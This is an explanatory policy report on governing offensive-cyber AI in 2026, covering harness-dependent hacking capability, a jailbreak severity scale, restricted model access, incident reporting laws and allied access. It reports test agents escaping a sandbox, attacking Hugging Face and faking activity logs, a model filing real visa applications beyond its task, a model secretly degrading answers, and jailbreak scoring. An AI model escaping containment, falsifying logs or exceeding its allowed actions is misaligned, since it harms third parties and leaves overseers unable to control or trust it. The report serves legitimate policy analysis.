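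In the second experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws, each of a different kind, in a program of about 550 lines. Their pipeline, which combined the same small model with conventional security tools and material they had prepared by hand, found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. When they removed the hand-built parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two and correctly named the type of flaw for only one.

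The other parts of the pipeline were responsible for almost all of the nine-out-of-nine result, so it would be badly wrong to report that a tiny model had found all nine flaws. The score isn't a good estimate of the pipeline's ability either, because the researchers had improved the pipeline over five versions using the same nine flaws. One early version got a perfect score by reading the answers in the program's comments. The researchers accept that the result may not apply to other software, and rely only on the difference between the two set-ups.

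### Does the danger belong to the model or to the system around it?

Riegler and colleagues conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, its tools and the test set-up combined. The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, gives it instructions, tools and a record of earlier work. If their conclusion is right, a government that restricts a model controls only one part of what makes an attack possible, and may have misjudged how much that part contributes.

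The small model's results are weak evidence about frontier models because it could do so little by itself. Riegler and colleagues cite a more relevant project, AgentFlow, which used AI to search for better harnesses. The same model's success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a working web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. That search needed 192 specialised processors for a week, which is probably more computing power than most small criminal groups could obtain.

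The choice of model also matters a great deal, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's Zero Energy range showed. Riegler and colleagues don't claim that harnesses matter more than models, and they never tried a larger model in their pipeline. The evidence supports testing models and harnesses together and reporting how much each contributes.

It also means that a developer's own test shows only the minimum a model can do, because someone with a better harness may get more out of it. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that this is a good argument for restricting access. If a developer can't know what strangers will get a model to do, it makes sense to limit who can try. They consider restriction necessary, but not enough by itself.

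They would therefore make whoever builds a harness responsible for assessing what it can do, since that party controls the system and can best foresee the results. The duty would apply to people who publish capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators and government buyers, but attackers would ignore it. European law doesn't clearly assign this duty to anyone. Under European Commission guidance, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the original developer's duties only if the changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Building a harness involves no training, so it wouldn't meet that threshold.

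#### Expertise as a barrier

One objection is that most attackers can't build a good harness. Riegler and colleagues needed months of work and specialist knowledge to get their pipeline to work, and the small model was nearly useless without the pipeline. On this view, restricting the strongest models still stops the typical attacker.

Riegler and colleagues accept that a lack of expertise limits the typical attacker. But they argue that policy on offensive AI is mainly aimed at state-backed groups, organised criminals and other persistent attackers, who have the necessary skills. They add that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it.

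That answer is convincing when the attackers are foreign intelligence services, but less so for the small water utility in the earlier example, which also faces criminals with modest skills. Keeping strong models away from those criminals would protect the utility at least until they could download a similar model and a harness that works with it.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic has proposed a way to measure one part of the problem, the severity of a jailbreak. This differs from how dangerous a model is, but the two are linked because restricting Mythos works only as long as Fable's safeguards hold.

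Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on four factors:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and types of attack it works on.
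- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick remedy.

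If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because an attacker who lost the jailbreak could get the same result with a public tool, and blocking it would protect nobody. As Riegler and colleagues describe the rule, the public tool must produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help. Without these conditions, a developer could excuse a serious jailbreak by pointing to a tool that only a few experts know how to use.

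Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

#### Scoring an invented case

Suppose someone posts a prompt on social media that gets a restricted request past a public model's safeguards. The model finds the missing check on the payroll website from the earlier example and writes a script that copies every payslip. The prompt works the first time and anyone can find it. But several weaker public models write the same script without a jailbreak, so the finding is CJS-0.

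Suppose the same prompt also makes the model find and exploit flaws in many encryption products, and no public tool can do this. The jailbreak would score high on all four factors. If a researcher had instead discovered the prompt after months of specialist work and reported it confidentially, the discoverability score would be zero but the other three would stay high.

Eight months later, an open-weight model can exploit the same flaws. The jailbreak's score drops to CJS-0, even though many companies still haven't installed the patches. The score correctly shows that the jailbreak no longer adds to what attackers can do, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sign that the danger has passed. One careless release could lower the scores of every other developer's jailbreaks in the same way.

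Amazon's June finding would probably have scored zero as well, because Anthropic reported that much weaker models could reproduce it. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic proposed it just after a costly dispute in which it would have helped the company. A score also depends on who chooses the public tools for comparison and how hard they try to make those tools work.

Outside researchers already have trouble with this kind of judgement. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience running FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. He and his co-authors report that developers listen to jailbreak findings but dispute their severity and decide by themselves when to update their safeguards. A common scale would help researchers most if someone other than the developer could apply it.

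### Has anyone outside the companies adopted it?

By early December 2026, no government or independent standards body appeared to have adopted the CJS scale, which Anthropic has been drafting with other companies. The White House did begin working with Anthropic on shared criteria for judging jailbreaks in June, while the export controls were still in force, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, which cites Politico. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* was more sceptical of the company's proposal.

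The closest thing to adoption came in November, when the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. This is still an industry project, since the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*). Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* called the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's proposal but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

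The Forum also uses four factors and a baseline that moves as public tools improve, but it scores each factor from 0 to 3. A 3 for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores 0 is not necessarily harmless, and that developers should still deal with it through their normal security practices. It is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

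Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government set the standards instead. Federal science, security and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as officials already classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Unlike the jailbreak scales, these levels would apply to models themselves, but the agencies would still have to choose the tests, the harness and the baseline.

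## Does restricting customers address the risks inside the companies?

An access programme limits which customers may use a model, but the developer's own staff use it first, often with fewer safeguards than any customer gets. To measure how well a model can attack a network, testers have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. In 2026, several models under test broke into other organisations' systems, which their testers had not intended.

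Restricting customers did not prevent an attack that started in OpenAI's own testing. In the same summer that OpenAI briefly limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers, agents (models that carry out long series of actions by themselves) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a stronger model that no customer could use.

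Anthropic requires a team that wants Red Team Access to attest that it limits outgoing network traffic, a precaution that had failed in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

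### How the incidents came to light

Hugging Face detected the break-in and stopped it without help, then disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models seem to have been looking for the answers to their test, and that nobody had told them to attack another company. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office.

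OpenAI then let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the investigators could examine only activity from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. So although the public knows a good deal about what the agents did, it has little evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

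In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

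Anthropic itself told the government about these false visa applications, but it detected them only in late September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The first application had gone unnoticed for about four months by then. The same group of incidents included a false report of a killing to the Philadelphia police.

| Incident | How it came to light | Reporting rule |
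|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI later identified its own models | Below California's threshold, according to state officials; reportable in the EU |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September | California's law did not cover it |
| Anthropic models enter other organisations' systems | Anthropic disclosed three cases in July and later a fourth | California's law did not cover the cases known by early September |
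| A Meta model reaches beyond its test environment | Meta disclosed it | California's law did not cover it |
| An Anthropic model files visa applications | Anthropic detected it and told the government | The White House demanded immediate disclosure only afterwards |

GovAI's September policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of such incidents from researchers, developers, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

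### Why California's law did not apply

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August an official from that office told a state hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth does not, but it has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

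- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether the models would deceive it.

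They were less sure about the first condition, since in July it was unclear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. The third condition is still the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage appears to have been limited.

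The state official gave his view before that investigation came out. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it has to report, even though reporting is meant to produce that information. Even a compulsory report need contain little more than the date and a short summary.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state never intended SB 53 to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit makes sense for a stolen laptop, but less sense for a model that escapes from a test and attacks another business.

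Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants SB 53 strengthened. California's attorney general is investigating the break-in.

### Should rules cover what happens behind closed doors?

Writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

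Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face case. They expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. Developers' internal models will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and may have fewer safeguards. The gap in capability could grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research, so a government that sees only released models would fall further behind.

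The June executive order does little about the risks inside the companies. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the government's review as timed to a model's release. Under that timetable, a model that a developer used internally for six months and never released would never require a review. The June export controls did cover Anthropic's foreign employees, but its American staff could have kept running the same tests.

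Developers have a good answer to part of this criticism. OpenAI switched off its filters to measure accurately how well the models could hack. If testers leave the filters on, a low score may mean only that the model refused, and the developer could then underestimate the model's abilities and release it. Britain's AISI also ran its Zero Energy test without safeguards. A ban on such tests would make it harder to decide which models to restrict.

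But this answer explains only why the filters were off. A developer can switch off a model's refusals and still keep it off the internet, monitor it and stop the test if something goes wrong. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models, so the policy question is who checks that the isolation works.

GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the serious ones, rules on which records developers must keep, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Legal protection matters because a company that expects punishment has less reason to look hard for problems.

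Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if a company must report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by doing a poor one. They suggest regular reports on unreleased models, with faster deadlines for the few incidents that need an urgent response. That would be less of a burden than a full report after every failed test.

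#### What the developers changed

After the break-in, OpenAI said it needed better alignment (making models behave as intended), stronger protections during cyber tests and closer monitoring of internal testing. It had also paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic told the White House that the activity behind the visa applications had stopped, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

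It is hard to judge how much these changes helped, because the investigators OpenAI let in had agreed to leave its fixes out of their work. Companies can also reverse voluntary changes. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels.

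### What Washington did

#### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

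Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. The agency sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC reportedly also intends to make senior executives testify under oath.

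The companies have to answer these demands, so the FTC may learn what the outside investigators agreed not to ask about. But the demands set no rules for internal testing. To penalise a company, the FTC would have to show that the company broke existing law. That would be straightforward if the company had made a false safety claim in an advertisement, but it would be harder to treat a break-in at another business during a test as a harm to consumers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks.

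#### The accord of 29 September

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities are the same document. President Trump uses the first name, and the second is the title on the text that he signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control:

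1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

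The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents. It covers training, so it applies before a model has any customers. On paper, the accord therefore addresses the gap in the access programmes. However, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally" binding. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

CNA reports that the companies also promised at their December meeting to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. That is a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may at first have no finished standard to check the controls against.

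The accord may be enforceable indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the FTC could act against a company that breaks a public promise. If a company claimed to have an outside auditor but had never hired one, the FTC could argue that it had deceived the public. The FTC would have more trouble proving that a company's controls weren't "robust", because the accord doesn't define the word. Cato also likes that companies choose their own auditors, since this avoids government licensing, but it lets a company choose a lenient one.

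In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies signed similar pledges in Paris, promising to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce these promises.

#### A duty without a penalty

After the visa incident, Trump's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies have a national security duty to immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm. UA.News and RMF24 report that the statement included no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

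A few days later the group put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later threatened to use export controls, in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer reports that the next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

The group's head, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that developers are responsible when their products hack websites. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he cited the visa applications as an example of why the group was considering mandatory reporting. If the group was still considering mandatory reporting, its earlier statement was a demand backed by political pressure and not yet a legal rule. The group's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

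### Which duties are binding?

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by late November, according to Tam's *United States*. Two bills in the U.S. House would change this. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require some developers to report to the Commerce Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more relevant to internal use because it would provide for federal oversight of model development as well as deployment.

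States have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also regularly (currently every quarter) send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

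Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California's recommendations for stronger legislation, published on 18 November, include continuing oversight of developers (Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*) but are not yet law.

| Measure | What it requires | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC demands | Records from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, but they set no rule for internal testing |
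| White House Accord (Joint Commitment) | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | Not directly; the FTC might act on a broken promise |
| Super Intelligence Force's statement | Immediate disclosure and repair | It names no penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes, but few incidents meet the definition |
| New York's RAISE Act | Faster incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |

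European law may reach further. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

Suppose in January 2027 a developer's agents escape from a test in New York and enter another company's network, without injuring anyone or doing much damage. According to Arnold and Llerena, the RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the developer could argue it has nothing to report within 72 hours. It would still owe the state its next quarterly summary of risks, but that might not describe the break-in. The state might again hear about the attack first from the company whose network was entered.

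## What does restricted access mean for other countries?

A foreign government, bank or utility that wants to use one of the strongest American models needs the developer to accept it as a user and the US government to let the developer serve it. On 12 June 2026, in a single letter, the Commerce Department withdrew the government's permission for every foreign user of Anthropic's two newest models.

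Even before then, in late May, Anthropic told EU officials negotiating for access to Mythos that it needed permission from the US government. Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, which relays a CNBC report, adds that the administration generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments because it wanted to keep the US lead in AI.

### Who got access, and when

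Britain started in the best position because its AISI was among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos. When ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April, they could therefore cite the government's own tests to warn that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any AISI had previously tested, according to CNA's *ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*. A day later, an Anthropic executive said that some British financial institutions would get access to Mythos the following week.

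Japan sought access to Mythos through the US government. Officials from its three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 12 May, and the Japanese government also asked the United States to let the banks use the model, according to Jiji Press in *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama said Bessent had promised access within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI* reports that, while the banks waited, Japan's financial regulator urged institutions to prepare short-term measures against AI-assisted attacks, including the option of suspending their systems. On 3 June the government announced that it and some banks had access. Major Japanese banks had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for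 security*.

Banks in the euro area had a harder time. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), at first approved of the restriction. In mid-April she called Anthropic a good example of a responsible company, according to Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic*. The ECB was studying how to defend against attacks that used Mythos, and by early May she was saying that it was at a disadvantage without the model.

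The ECB supervises about 111 of the largest banks in the euro area, including local subsidiaries of Wall Street banks that had access to Mythos. It called the banks to a meeting on 26 May and urged the American ones to share what they had learned with their European competitors. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, said in The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026) that attackers might now take 30 minutes to work out a flaw from its patch, rather than weeks. He had already told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" in an interview covered by CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks*.

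A bank without access to Mythos can still install patches faster than it does now. But it can't use Mythos to search for vulnerabilities in software it wrote for itself, and no outside supplier will send it patches for that software.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest among these allies. Anthropic offered it access in late May, but the terms were still unsettled. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The June export controls then complicated the talks. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

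By then Mythos 5 was no longer the latest version. A Commission spokesperson said ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The article also cites a person who said AISI had not received it either, so Britain's early access to one model did not entitle it to the next. AISI did test OpenAI's newest models later in the year, so access varied by company and by model.

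#### India's small experiments

India got access by November but has made little use of it. The government's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is running small cybersecurity experiments in controlled environments. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agency was wary of exposing large amounts of government and infrastructure data to a powerful model on someone else's servers.

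To find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, Mythos has to read the code or examine the running system, and it then produces a list of ways to attack the grid. The concern is that CERT-In would be giving a foreign company's computers access to the code or system, and getting the list back from them. CERT-In had also recently revealed that AI agents had gained access to sensitive data belonging to Indian firms, and the newspaper reported that the agents were Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

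The NSA's reported use of Mythos for offensive operations may add to such worries, although there is no public evidence that the NSA can see other customers' data. India wants to protect its banks, telecom networks and power systems. Tests on small datasets can help CERT-In judge the model, but they won't secure those systems.

### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

When the administration let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, only American organisations could use it. Foreign institutions' access stayed uncertain well after the controls formally ended. The shutdown also hurt companies with international staff. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, the legal software company that sued the US government, complained that its developers in Canada had lost access to the models.

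Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, that the shutdown showed the danger of relying on American models. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and those left out. It also argued that keeping models from foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments, including the American one, would need in a global crisis.

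*The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, written by Matthew Ferren for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the fullest case that the shutdown harmed American interests. Ferren, who previously worked on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, argues that the administration wants allies to build on American AI rather than China's, but that they will do so only if they trust it. He blames Anthropic as well as the government. The day before the shutdown, the company had apologised because Fable 5 had been secretly limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. Foreign buyers therefore had to worry that the government might cut off the model and that the developer might weaken it without telling anyone.

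Ferren also thought the restrictions wasted the head start. He wanted as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some attackers got them too, because China would eventually have its own equivalent of Mythos. He objected to sudden, unexplained restrictions on allies, but still supported tighter controls on the advanced chips that Chinese firms obtain through loopholes.

Other critics expected customers to switch suppliers. CEPA argued that European and Asian customers were now looking to less erratic suppliers, including Chinese makers of open-weight models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also suggested that countries might turn to Chinese AI.

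Governments' later behaviour only partly supports these predictions. ENISA and CERT-In both accepted Mythos after the shutdown, and ENISA was willing to take an older version, so they evidently still thought American models were worth having. The lasting damage may be that governments now spend money on a backup they would not otherwise have wanted.

### How far can a country replace access with its own AI?

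French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey in Britain, cite his warning in *Sovereign by necessity?* and ask what a country without a leading AI developer can do about it. They published the paper in August, before peer review, because events were moving quickly.

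They argue that almost no country can train its own frontier model and keep up. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. Britain has strong AI researchers and a new public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which draws about 5 megawatts. But a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much power.

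Spending more doesn't necessarily bring independence. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips. To get them, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects, about 70% of which involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

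Catching up with an older model is much easier. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's model. Most countries wouldn't need to train one at all. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures, with rough costs:

- Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
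- Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field would cost a few million dollars per model.
- Staff who can test and operate models would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

This would also address much of CERT-In's concern, because sensitive data would stay on computers that India controls. But the model would be weaker. On ExploitBench, a test that asks models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a national fallback as "a floor, not parity". However, much defensive work, such as sorting through security logs and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the strongest model.

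Suppose a small Portuguese water company wants to check its pump-control software. It could download Kimi K3 for free, but the developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors, which the company could never justify buying. It would need a national or European computing centre to run the model for it. Woodward and Rogoyski favour such shared centres for small countries, and advise governments to practise switching from an American model to the fallback before they need it.

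Open-weight models can also become hard to get. In July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open-weight models, arguing that defenders need tools comparable to those of attackers, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store copies of the weights rather than rely on a website or cloud service that might withdraw them.

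Their paper generalises from one shutdown, as they acknowledge, and many of its cost figures are rough estimates from non-academic sources. But its main conclusion doesn't depend on exact costs, because even if a frontier training run cost half as much as they think, very few countries could pay for a new one every year. They also caution that a government with little money would almost certainly get more protection today from improving the basic security of its infrastructure than from training a model.

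### Who could guarantee access?

Because a fallback is weaker, Woodward and Rogoyski also want to make access more dependable. They propose that dependent countries negotiate standing assurances like those for energy supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access stops. They also want developers to keep serving allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when other users lose access.

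A developer can't guarantee by itself that a foreign customer will get notice before losing access. Anthropic could promise ENISA 30 days' notice, but the Commerce Department's June letter took effect at once, and such a promise would not have entitled Anthropic to ignore it.

The guarantee would have to bind the US government. The quickest way to give it would be for the Commerce Department to exempt named allied organisations from its controls. It did something similar on 26 June, when it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. However, the department could also cancel such an exemption. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave 18 close allies preferential treatment under a new rule on chips and model weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations had taken effect.

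Congress could make the promise more durable by writing the exemption into export law. According to a later Council on Foreign Relations analysis, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the government improvises with powers designed for other purposes. If the exemption were law, a future administration would at least have to go back to Congress to remove it, unless Congress had also allowed the president to suspend it in an emergency.

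An agreement between governments would work differently, by attaching serious consequences to a broken promise. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries use their own strengths as leverage. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips. But most countries have no equivalent, and those with the least to offer often most need help with their defences.

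The guarantee that Woodward and Rogoyski propose can't replace a fallback if, as they conclude, such assurances are "never fully credible". Their history of satellite navigation supports this doubt. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European countries had been American allies for decades, yet they still paid for their own system, Galileo.

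It would also have to specify the version of the model. The version ENISA received in September would satisfy a promise of "access to Mythos", even if American organisations were already using a better one. The promise would also need the developer's agreement, because an export exemption permits Anthropic to serve an ally but doesn't require it to.

American officials would reasonably object to promising access to an organisation that might later turn out to have ties to the Chinese Communist Party, as the White House claimed about one foreign Mythos user in early June.

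A narrower guarantee could deal with this. Officials could suspend one organisation for a stated reason, but would have to consult an allied government before cutting off the whole country. This would still have let them act against a suspicious telecom company in June, while giving ENISA's talks and Japan's banks some protection. The guarantee seems worth negotiating because it would make interruptions rarer, even if it couldn't rule them out.

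### China's draft export ban

China is the obvious alternative supplier, but its government is also moving to control who gets its companies' models. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of exports that are banned or require a licence.

China has proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and modifying malicious code, according to Expansión's *China busca limitar la exportación de tecnologías de IA* (2026). The Commerce Ministry argued that attackers could use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that it would threaten everyone's security in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities". The state-run Global Times carries the ministry's statement in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.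 Another proposed ban covers AI agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

It is unclear how the ban on malicious code would apply to a general-purpose model. Nobody sells Kimi K3 as a hacking tool, but it attempted attacks when AISI and CAISI tested it. Read narrowly, the ban would cover only software built for attacks, but a broader reading might require a Chinese company to weaken a strong model's cyber abilities before giving foreigners access to it.

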